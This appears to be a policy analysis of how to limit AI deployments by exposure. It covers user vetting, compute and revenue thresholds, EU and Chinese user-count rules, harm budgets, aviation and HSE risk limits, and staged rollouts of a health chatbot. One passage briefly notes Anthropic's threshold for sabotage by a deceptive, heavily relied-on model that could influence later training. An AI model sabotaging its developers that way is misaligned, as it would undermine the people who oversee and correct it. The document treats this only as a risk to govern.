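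### One malicious user in a million

Suppose one person in a million would use a model to cause a catastrophe if they had access to it. If users are a random sample of the population, the chance that N users include at least one such person is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ, the same formula as for one-in-a-million harmful answers.

Now suppose that the company vets its users and turns away 99% of the dangerous ones. The share falls to one in 100 million.

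| Users (N) | Chance of at least one dangerous user, no vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 63% |

A company that cut its users from ten million to one million would still have a 63% chance of admitting at least one dangerous person. To reduce that chance to 1% by limiting numbers alone, it could admit only about 10,000 people. With vetting, it could admit a million at the same 1% risk.

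Limiting the number of users reduces the expected number of dangerous users proportionally, from ten to one in this example. This is a real gain if each dangerous user could cause only a modest loss, but it helps little if a single success would be intolerable.

A dangerous user who gains access still has to get past the model's refusals and carry out the plan. If only one in 100 such users would succeed, the chance of a catastrophe among a million unvetted users is 1%, the same as the chance of admitting a dangerous person when users are vetted. If vetting and refusals fail independently, using both would reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 0.01%.

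The figures could also be too optimistic. People who want to misuse a model will try harder than others to get it, so a small release that is open to anyone may attract a disproportionate number of them. Identity checks show who someone is, which is weak evidence of what they intend, and a criminal can steal a trusted person's account. Because people who intend misuse are so rare, nobody can directly measure whether vetting stops 99% of them.

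Even so, limiting who gets access is usually a better defence against catastrophic misuse than limiting how many people do. OpenAI's framework lists identity checks and different access levels for different users as possible safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 plans include vetting partners' trustworthiness and their projects' benefits before adjusting the usual safeguards for them. Google may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers.

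Governments also restricted access to some models in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Restricting the release of models with advanced hacking skills can help defenders as well as keep attackers out. OpenAI argues that these models should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do, which requires giving the right people access first.

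### Compute and revenue

Lawmakers often use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier" model ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so this gate can apply before any test of the model.

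The link between training compute and capability weakens as methods improve. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a model trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations would match one trained two years earlier with 10²⁵, yet fall well below the EU's line. OpenAI also observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A developer can also get more capability from the same amount of training compute by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by letting a model work longer on each question.

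Revenue is a poor guide to harm. A startup with a free chatbot could have 50 million users and hardly any sales, while a company with high revenue might offer its model to only 1,000 people. SB 53 nonetheless reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. This threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't avoid the heaviest duties by moving a model into a subsidiary.

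### Harm without a dangerous capability

The case for exposure gates starts from ordinary failures. A chatbot that sometimes gives a wrong medicine dose has no dangerous capability as these frameworks define it, yet in the large release with deeper reliance it would injure 78,000 people a year.

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the 78,000 injuries caused by the chatbot were grave, they would easily exceed that threshold. But OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the harm is also "net new", meaning that older tools could not have caused it in the same way or at the same scale, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Bad medical advice is much older than AI, and a company can correct a chatbot once it notices the injuries. Harm that builds up slowly from familiar mistakes will therefore tend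 not to meet either criterion.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, sets a lower threshold. Its definition of systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but only from a single incident. An accident in which a chatbot contributed to 51 deaths would therefore meet the threshold, but 5,000 deaths it contributed to in separate incidents would not.

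In Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the capability levels automatically counts as an acceptable risk for deployment, however many users it has. The gates with the clearest published rules therefore respond to only one part of the harm, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all explain that other policies deal with less severe risks.

The frameworks do take some account of scale and reliance:

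| | Where scale or reliance matters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability | Requires safeguards against a misaligned model |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Scale of possible harm and release strategy | Affects which safeguards are enough |
| Google | Scope of the deployment | Affects whether the remaining risk is acceptable once a model reaches a capability level |
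| Anthropic | AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have access to sensitive assets | Forms part of the threshold for sabotage risk |

None of these provisions specifies a number of users. Google comes close to counting exposure when it notes that small private deployments may pose much less risk than large public ones. But its framework only lets a small scale help justify releasing a dangerous model, and doesn't require a review of a less capable model when many people use it. OpenAI reviews a model again after a significant change in how the model is deployed. Its examples include releasing the model's weights, but not growth from one million to 100 million users.

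Anthropic's policy goes furthest in counting usage, with a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". Its sabotage threshold combines reliance and autonomy with the model's ability to deceive. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use heavily, because those systems could influence how the companies train and test later models. A model with 2,000 users at one AI laboratory could therefore reach the threshold, while a companion app with 50 million lonely users might not. That makes sense for sabotage, but other rules would have to cover the app's ordinary failures.

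### The EU's 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act bases its strictest duties on user numbers. They apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies publish their own counts every six months, and the European Commission then decides whether to designate a service as "very large".

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to PPC Land (2026), it must now:

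- assess its risks to public security, elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' physical and mental well-being, among others
- reduce those risks
- carry out a risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them
- pay for an independent audit each year
- publish a database of its advertisements
- give approved researchers access to data.

Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, as Hajdari notes in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

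The designation came late. In October 2025 OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, already 2.7 times the threshold, and the figure had reached 159.1 million by the time of the designation. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the duties apply from January 2027, about 15 months after the October report. Even without growth, 120 million monthly users over 15 months add up to 1.8 billion user-months.

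The figure of 120.4 million was far above the threshold, so the number was not the obstacle. Part of the delay probably came from fitting a chatbot into a law written for platforms and search engines. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers some questions by searching the web and others without doing so. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they had proposed ways to designate it three years earlier. EU lawmakers also pressed the Commission about its timing, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*.

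A slow gate needs a lower threshold. ChatGPT search's user count grew by 32% between the two reports, which covered periods six months apart. At that pace, it would double in 15 months. A regulator that wanted the duties in force when a service reached 45 million users would therefore have to start the process at about 22 million. A company can react much faster, because it can count yesterday's users from its own logs.

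The 159.1 million figure also leaves out people who used ChatGPT only to chat. Many of the conversations about distress and personal decisions discussed earlier may need no web search, so the count could miss the people most at risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the designation may still cover the chat function, either as part of the service or as a "related system". The Commission will have to settle this as it supervises OpenAI.

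The 45 million threshold differs from a rollout gate in that a service can keep growing after passing it, and the duties begin only months later. Enforcement can take longer still. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess its risks properly. The duty to assess risky new features before launch is closer to a gate, but it applies only after designation.

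### China's rules for human-like AI

China uses a much lower threshold for a narrower group of products. Its measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI that imitates a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as a virtual friend or partner. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, after major changes to the technology, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

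China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users is about 1,400 times lower than the EU's as a share of the population. The pre-launch assessment is also a true gate, because app stores must check that a provider has completed it before they list the app.

The assessment is closer to the harm formula than any of the company frameworks are. It covers the number of users, how long they use the service, their ages, and how the provider responds when a user is in crisis. Time matters because 100,000 people who chat for three hours a day have 36 times the exposure of the same number who chat for five minutes. Age matters because minors may be less able to recognise manipulation or a bad answer. The provider must also remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI.

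The definition is the weak point, because the rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education. A company could avoid them by calling its companion a work assistant with a friendly manner. Users can also become attached to a general chatbot that wasn't designed as a companion. Singer and Sheehan (2026) noted in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the draft definition was broad enough to cover nearly all public chatbots, but they doubted that regulators would apply it that broadly.

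Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing that would depend less on labels. A conversation would count as emotional if the system met two of three conditions: it detects the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it follows a structured empathetic style. A regulator could test a work assistant for these features whatever its maker called it.

The fines are small, at most about $30,000 even when a violation endangers life and causes harm. The authorities can also suspend new registrations, which temporarily caps the number of users, or order a provider to stop the service. These powers matter far more to a growing company than the fines do. Latham & Watkins mentions no user threshold higher than those already given. A companion app that grew from 100,000 monthly users to ten million would have 100 times the exposure, but growth alone would not trigger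 another assessment. A deployer can avoid this gap by repeating its review each time exposure grows by a set multiple.

### Business users and end users in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines capability with reach. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations can still fall under the Act's rules for systemic risk if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data and test results. Two of the criteria count users:

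- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no threshold.

Neither number alone determines the classification, because the Commission weighs both with the other criteria. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission therefore probably could not classify a model with modest capabilities as a systemic risk only because hundreds of millions of people use it, even though its ordinary failures would multiply with use just as a more capable model's would.

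Counting business users can be misleading too. Suppose 10,000 bakeries each use one model to answer 50 customers, for a total of 500,000 people, while 20 companies use another model, including a health app with ten million patients. Only the bakeries' model would pass the threshold, even though the other serves at least 20 times as many people. Still, counting at the level of the model has an important advantage, because a defect in the model can affect every product built on it.

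### Small systems with high stakes

A user threshold can miss serious harm in small systems. Australia refunded about 381,000 people over Robodebt, less than 1% of a threshold of 45 million users. Michigan's computer system made about 40,000 fraud findings without an investigator. Strictly speaking, Robodebt had one user, a government department, and the people who received the debts were subject to the system's decisions. For automated decisions, a gate should therefore count the people affected or the decisions made.

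A rollout gate can also depend on the type of use. The EU AI Act treats AI that helps decide who gets public benefits, jobs or credit as high-risk, however few people it affects. Such a rule can apply before the system helps make its first decision, but it depends on definitions, as China's does. The EU Act doesn't cover systems that only follow rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt.

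Companies also find it hard to control how people use a general product. A company can market a chatbot as a writing assistant while a tenth of its conversations are about health. Measuring how people use the chatbot is more accurate than relying on the company's description.

### Sudden costs and split services

A fixed threshold can discourage growth. A service with 44.9 million EU users avoids the strictest duties, but all of them apply at 45 million. When PPC Land reported the new designations, the gaming platform Roblox was only 1.6 million users above the threshold. For a company that close, a small change in how it counts users could help more than an improvement in safety. The Commission relies on companies' own counts, though it reserves the right to question their methods.

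The burden also depends on what the duties cost. If audits and risk assessments cost $10 million a year, that is about 22 cents per user for a company with 45 million users, but $100 per user for one with 100,000. A low threshold is therefore reasonable for a cheap duty, such as filing an assessment, and a high one for a full independent audit. Adding duties at several thresholds also leaves a company less to gain by staying just below any one of them.

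Rules also need a way for services to leave the stricter tier. The Commission ended the adult site Stripchat's designation in May 2025 after the site's user numbers fell below the threshold, and the extra duties stopped four months later. For an AI system, a smaller user base may not mean less harm if the remaining users are the most dependent, as may have happened with GPT-4o.

A company can avoid a user threshold by splitting its service. Suppose it runs ten companion apps on the same model under different names, each with 90,000 monthly users. Each app is below China's threshold of 100,000, but one defect could affect up to 900,000 people. The remedy is to add up the users of all products that share a likely cause of failure, such as a model or an update system. A model supplier may not know how many people use its customers' products, but it can count the requests those customers send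 and require large customers to report their user numbers.

A deployer should use several gates, any of which can stop a release, because no single count works for every kind of harm. For the health chatbot, the company could test each new model for dangerous capabilities and restrict access if it finds any. Because the chatbot gives health advice, it would also need a safety review before anyone uses it. After launch, the company could count weekly health questions across all its products and measure the share of wrong answers that users act on without checking. If that share doubled, the gate would trigger even if no new users had joined.

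## Setting the exposure limit at each gate

A gate based on user numbers needs an actual number. The deployer first chooses a harm budget, B. A release stays within the budget if

N × u × p × h × s ≤ B

Solving for N gives the exposure limit in users:

maximum users = B ÷ (u × upper bound on p × h × s)

The formula uses an upper bound on p because the deployer seldom knows the true failure rate. If the budget counts cases, such as injuries, s equals 1.

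### The health chatbot at the gate

Suppose the company accepts ten serious injuries a week. The chatbot has passed 30,000 tests without a failure, so by the rule of three its failure rate is at most one in 10,000. Each user asks ten questions a week, and 1% of failures lead to a serious injury. The limit is 10 ÷ (10 × 0.0001 × 0.01), or one million users. The large release, with ten million users, would cause 100 serious injuries a week at that failure rate.

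If each user comes to ask 30 questions a week and 5% of failures lead to an injury, the limit falls to 10 ÷ (30 × 0.0001 × 0.05), or about 67,000 users. A company that had already admitted a million people could then expect up to 150 injuries a week, even though it had added no users and left the model unchanged. It therefore has to recheck the gate whenever reliance deepens. With a million users and a failure rate p of at most 0.0001, the upper estimate of injuries stays within the budget of 10 a week only while u × h (weekly questions per user times the share of failures that lead to an injury) is at most 0.1. The company can track this product, which rises by 21% if u and h each rise by 10%.

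The same formula shows how much testing a planned release needs:

clean tests needed = 3 × N × u × h × s ÷ B

Keeping a million users after reliance deepens would take 450,000 clean tests instead of 30,000.

### Which guess matters most

Doubling any factor in the denominator halves the limit. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the first calculation | Maximum users |
|---|---|
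| None | 1 million |
| 12 uses a week instead of 10 | 830,000 |
| One failure in the 30,000 tests instead of none | about 640,000 |
| Budget of five injuries a week instead of ten | 500,000 |
| h of 5% instead of 1% | 200,000 |
| h of 0.1% instead of 1% | 10 million |
| Same average u and h, but 5% of users are heavy users who rarely catch errors | 174,000 |

The last row uses the two groups from the earlier example, in which heavy users suffered most of the injuries.

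The company can measure u from its logs to within a few per cent, but it may not know h to within a factor of five. If u has an uncertainty factor of 1.2 and h has one of 5, the combined factor is about 5.05, so better logs would barely reduce it. Spending money on measuring h would reduce it far more.

Suppose volunteers receive 300 planted errors, and three lead to an action that would have injured someone. The best estimate of h is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%, and using that bound lowers the limit to roughly 390,000 users. Using upper bounds for both p and h is cautious, because the chance that both are too low is only about one in 400 if the two studies are independent. But a strict bound on p gives little protection if the company multiplies it by an optimistic guess for h.

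### Capping the total or the risk per use

A budget of ten injuries a week caps total harm. A regulator could instead cap expected harm per use, for example at one injury per million uses. The table compares the two caps for the chatbot with ten uses a week and an h of 1%.

| Users | Highest failure rate under a cap of ten injuries a week | Clean tests needed | Injuries a week under a cap of one per million uses |
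|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | about 30 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |

A system that qualifies once under the per-use cap can keep growing, but the total cap requires the failure rate to fall as fast as exposure grows.

The total cap is far too lenient for small releases. With 1,000 users, it would allow dangerous advice in one use out of ten and about 520 injuries a year. It also depends on how the regulator draws the boundaries, since ten companies with a million users each would be allowed ten times as many injuries in total as one company with ten million users. The per-use cap avoids both problems but would accept 1,000 injuries a week from a very popular service, even if that service could easily afford to prevent most of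 them. It seems best to apply a per-use cap to every release and add a total cap once a service grows.

### Limits per flight hour and the number of crashes

Aviation regulators limit the risk per flight hour. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large aircraft, failures with worse effects should be rarer. A failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people should happen no more than about once in ten million flight hours. One that could kill more people, usually by destroying the aircraft, should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

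The figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

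The FAA also states the standard in terms of total exposure, saying that nobody should expect such a failure during the entire life of all aircraft of that type. The two versions can require different failure rates. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours, and a failure with a rate of one per billion hours has about a 9% chance of happening at least once. With 10,000 aircraft, the chance is about 59%. A very popular aircraft would therefore need a lower failure rate per hour to meet the second version. The FAA cautions that its figures are not accident-rate goals and that meeting them is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

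In the 1990s the total number of crashes became a concern, even though flying was not becoming more dangerous. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) noted that the US rate, 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, had been flat for two decades. It cited a Boeing projection that an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015 unless the global accident rate fell. The National Civil Aviation Review Commission's *Avoiding Aviation Gridlock and Reducing the Accident Rate* (1997) forecast a large airliner accident every seven to ten days by 2010 and predicted that the public would find the growing number unacceptable. Both commissions called for an 80% cut in the accident rate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that fatal commercial accidents in the United States could otherwise rise to nine a year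 by 2007.

The weekly crashes did not happen. According to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, airlines had ten fatal accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, when they operated 38 million flights. One crash a week would have been 52 a year, although Boeing may have counted some crashes in which nobody died. The fatal accident rate has also kept falling. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives figures from the airlines' trade association: one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. With that improvement, traffic could grow by 60% without increasing the number of fatal accidents.

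Chatbots can grow much faster than air traffic. An 80% cut in the failure rate over ten years offsets fivefold growth, but the health chatbot would need a 90% cut, perhaps within months, to offset growth from one million users to ten million. Aviation's method of reaching very low failure rates is also hard to copy. Engineers can't test an aircraft for three billion hours, so they make sure no single failure is catastrophic and calculate the chance that several parts fail together. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion. A chatbot company could combine a model, a separate filter and a pharmacist, but multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk if they tend to miss the same errors.

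### Individual risk and societal risk

Airlines had fewer fatal accidents in 2025 than in 2024, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. Accidents like this are why regulators of hazardous industries look at the risk of one accident with many victims separately from the risk to each person.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out limits of both kinds. Industry widely uses it, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues. For a member of the public, HSE regards a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. HSE describes the figures as guidelines.

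Suppose one in 100 injuries caused by the chatbot is fatal. A user who relies on it lightly uses it 520 times a year and has a yearly risk of death of about one in 190,000. For a user who relies on it more deeply, the risk is about one in 13,000. Both risks are below HSE's upper limit for an individual, but deeper reliance among ten million users would cause 780 deaths a year. HSE recognises that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society will not accept, so meeting the individual limit is not enough.

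For accidents with many victims, HSE uses FN curves, which show how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Suppose a service has three possible defects: one has a one in ten chance each year of harming 100 people, another a one in 100 chance of harming 1,000, and the third a one in 1,000 chance of harming 10,000. The service's curve would show, for each of these sizes, the expected number of events per year that harm at least that many people.

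| People harmed in one event | Expected events a year now | With ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.011 | 0.111 |
| 10,000 or more | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 or more | 0 | 0.001 |

As a service grows, each defect harms more people but does not occur more often. If a regulator allowed an event with 1,000 or more victims at most once in 50 years (0.02 a year), this service would pass now but fail after growing tenfold. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for hazardous industrial sites, likewise says that identical installations in different surroundings pose the same hazard but have different consequences.

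By its own criterion, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The number came from a political decision. HSE had examined the risks to people living around the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, Parliament discussed the results, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

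Applying the criterion to accidents of other sizes requires another judgement. One simple rule is to keep frequency times deaths constant, which would allow an accident with 500 deaths once in 50,000 years. A regulator who thinks one accident with 500 deaths is worse than ten with 50 could set a stricter limit, such as once in 500,000 years. HSE also warns that the criterion may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. In practice, the criterion is mainly a guide. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says that HSE's policy is not to enforce risk reduction for purely societal risks, though it encourages affordable voluntary measures.

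### Dams, buildings and what carries over to AI

Dam and building rules often set stricter requirements where more people are at risk, without estimating how often accidents will happen. US federal guidelines rate a dam as high-hazard if its failure would probably kill someone, whatever its present condition. The International Building Code, the basis of most US building codes, puts a hall where more than 300 people gather in a higher risk category than an ordinary office, so the hall has to withstand stronger winds and earthquakes.

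An AI regulator could copy these classes by requiring more tests and faster repair at each tenfold increase in users. But a hall's capacity is fixed and known before it is built, whereas a chatbot can outgrow its class within months. Either the class would have to change with the current number of users, or the company would have to meet the next class's requirements before it grew.

HSE's planning advice is also useful because it limits how many people come near an existing hazard. HSE advises against most significant housing developments where the yearly risk of death would exceed one in 100,000, a tenth of the limit for people already living near a plant. Refusing permission for new houses costs much less than making an existing plant safer. Similarly, holding back new users is easier than withdrawing a chatbot from people who already depend on it.

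FN curves are harder to apply to AI. They miss harm that builds up across separate incidents, so 1,500 chatbot injuries a week would never appear as one large accident. The frequencies are also much harder to estimate because AI has a short history and changes with each update. A deployer can still choose a bad but plausible event and limit the damage it could do.

Suppose a faulty update raises the chatbot's failure rate to 1% for the week it takes the company to notice and undo it. With ten uses a week and an h of 1%, the update would cause one injury per 1,000 users. If hospitals can promptly treat 500 extra patients a week, as in the earlier example, the limit is 500,000 users, half the limit from the weekly budget. The company should apply the lower limit. If it could undo the update within a day, the limit for this event would rise to 3.5 million, and the weekly budget would again set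 the lower limit.

### Proposals for quantitative AI thresholds

Few AI companies publish limits of this kind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly decide what risk to accept by using capability thresholds as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 10% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework specifies how many casualties or how much financial damage would count as severe harm, but not what probability of that harm the company would accept. A complete threshold needs both a severity and a probability, such as a chance below one in 10,000 a year of an event that kills 1,000 people.

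*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to several proposals to add quantitative risk levels and models of specific scenarios, which break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. For the chatbot, suppose one update in 20 introduces a dosing defect, tests miss 10% of such defects, and 20% of the missed ones go unnoticed for a week. The chance that an update introduces a defect that tests miss and that goes unnoticed for a week is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 1,000. With 24 updates a year, the annual chance is about 2.4%. If each of the three guesses is independently uncertain by a factor of three, the combined factor is about 6.7, which gives an annual range of 0.4% to 16%.

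*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version of this method, which engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors list hazards from a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They place each risk in a band for likelihood and another for severity, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. The bands can span a factor of ten, because precise probabilities would be misleading for events that have never happened. If the failure rate in the exposure formula is known only to within a factor of ten, the limit might be between one million and ten million users, and a cautious deployer would use one million.

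An engineer can assess a power station by combining the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that AI is harder to assess because nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in a way its designers never considered, and its behaviour can change with further training. A scenario model is still useful for finding the weakest safeguard, even when the final probability it gives is doubtful.

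Many organisations instead judge marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers choose different baselines, which makes their judgements hard to compare. If each company uses the latest rival model as its baseline, the risk can also rise gradually, which an absolute limit would prevent. For example, ten releases that are each 5% riskier than the one before would raise the risk by 63%, although every company could call its own addition small.

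### Who may set a harm budget

A company that sets its own harm budget decides how many people it may injure while it earns money from them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks but gave most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, because those best placed to reduce the risk are not the ones who suffer most from it.

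The experts also judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if current practices continued. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, roughly 100 times the frequency at which HSE would call an accident with 50 deaths intolerable. The comparison is loose because HSE's criterion covers deaths at a single site, and Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. But a gap this large suggests that the public should help decide what risk is acceptable.

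According to the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, Britain's Parliament defines the public attitude to major industrial hazards, with help from experts and in consultation with those who may benefit or be harmed, and gives the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) the power to enforce the law. HSE said that the public ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how companies control them, although some experts thought that estimates of nuclear risk were too difficult for most people and would only provoke objections.

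For a consumer chatbot, a regulator could set the largest permitted budget and say which injuries count, and each company could choose a smaller budget. The company would publish its values for u, p and h with the evidence for each, because a strict budget constrains little if the company can choose h to suit itself. The regulator also has to say what one budget covers. HSE treats everything that one company controls at one site as a single activity, and for AI the equivalent could be all the products that share a model.

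### When delay also has victims

A limit on users can cause harm if the system is safer than what it replaces. The best current example is Waymo, whose taxis had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the distance Waymo's taxis travelled, that is about three such crashes instead of 58.

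A fair calculation subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway:

net harm per period = N × u × (harm per use with the system − harm per use without it)

For taxis, N × u is the number of miles. At four million miles a week, the result is 4 × (0.01 − 0.21), or 0.8 fewer serious crashes a week. This is close to Waymo's estimate that it prevented about one every eight days at that scale.

A budget that ignores the baseline would lead to more serious crashes here. Suppose a regulator allowed Waymo one serious crash a year. At three crashes per 271.3 million miles, the company could drive about 90 million miles a year instead of 208 million. If people drove the other 118 million miles themselves, they would have about 25 serious crashes, compared with about 1.3 for Waymo's cars.

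Three crashes is a small sample, but the 95% upper bound on their rate is only about a seventh of the human rate. The other limits of the data matter more. Waymo publishes the figures itself, although it uses legally required crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers. The comparison covers only surface streets in five areas with little snow and does not adjust for the time of day, and the human rate includes drunk drivers and older cars. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge the effect on deaths alone. A record of past crashes can't rule out a future update that makes every car fail at once, so the limit for a single bad event still applies.

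Trips that passengers would not otherwise have taken could offset part of the safety gain. Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury is 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so Waymo still reduces injuries as long as more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving.

Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If cars 10% safer than human drivers could replace a billion miles of human driving a year, each year of delay would result in 21 more serious crashes. Early release could still do more harm in the long run if a well-publicised accident turned the public against a later, much safer version, or if companies lost interest in improving a car they could already sell.

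Nobody knows yet whether delaying the health chatbot would prevent injuries or cause them. If the chatbot causes one injury per million uses and the alternatives cause 0.4, the net harm is 0.6, and a budget of ten extra injuries a week allows 1.7 million users. If the alternatives cause 1.5, each week of delay for ten million users leads to 50 more injuries, and a budget for net harm sets no upper limit on users. HSE objects to relying only on a comparison of costs and benefits, because that puts no upper limit on the risk to an individual. The chatbot may also injure different people from those it helps.

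The calculation has to treat the chatbot and its alternatives alike. The figure of one injury per million uses is based on an upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate. If the true rate is a fifth of that bound, the chatbot causes 0.2 injuries per million uses and is safer than alternatives that cause 0.4, although the upper bound made it look more dangerous. More clean tests would narrow the range for the chatbot but not for the alternatives. A company that wants to argue that delay causes deaths should compare injuries among people who have the chatbot with injuries among similar people who don't.

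## Widening access in stages and reversing it

A company can make that comparison by releasing the chatbot in stages, because at each stage some people have it while similar people are still waiting. Stages also limit how many people a defect can reach before anyone notices it.

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a method in which a small share of users or traffic, called the canary, gets the new version first. The rest keeps the old version as a control, and engineers compare the two before widening the release. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, this first stage usually lasts a few hours to a day, and shares of 10%, 50% and 100% follow. A few hours is enough to notice a fivefold rise in crashes, but a chatbot can recommend the wrong dose without crashing, so it needs longer stages and different measurements.

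### Five stages for the health chatbot

Suppose ten million people are eligible for the health chatbot. With the same expected failure rate (one in 10,000 uses) and harm budget (ten injuries a week) as before, the company could plan the release like this:

| Stage | Uses a week | Minimum time | What to measure | Proceed if | Roll back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 staff | 10,000 | 1 week | Failures, and anything that testers find odd | Someone has investigated every concern | More than 5 failures in a week |
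| 10,000 volunteers | 100,000 | 4 weeks | Failures by type, and how many planted errors users act on | About 10 failures a week or fewer, and h no higher than 1% | More than 20 failures in a week |
| Random 1% (100,000 people) | 1 million | 4 weeks | The same, plus signs of dependence | About 100 failures a week or fewer | More than 130 failures in a week |
| Random 10% (1 million people) | 10 million | 12 weeks | The same, plus injuries compared with people still waiting | About 100 failures a week or fewer | More than 1,100 failures or 20 injuries in a week |
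| Everyone (10 million people) | 100 million | No end date | The same, with heavy users counted separately | Expected injuries stay within the budget | More than 1,100 failures in a week |

If the failure rate is as expected, a count would exceed any given one of these rollback limits by chance in fewer than one week in 500. When a count is too high to widen access but too low to trigger a rollback, the company stays at that stage and investigates.

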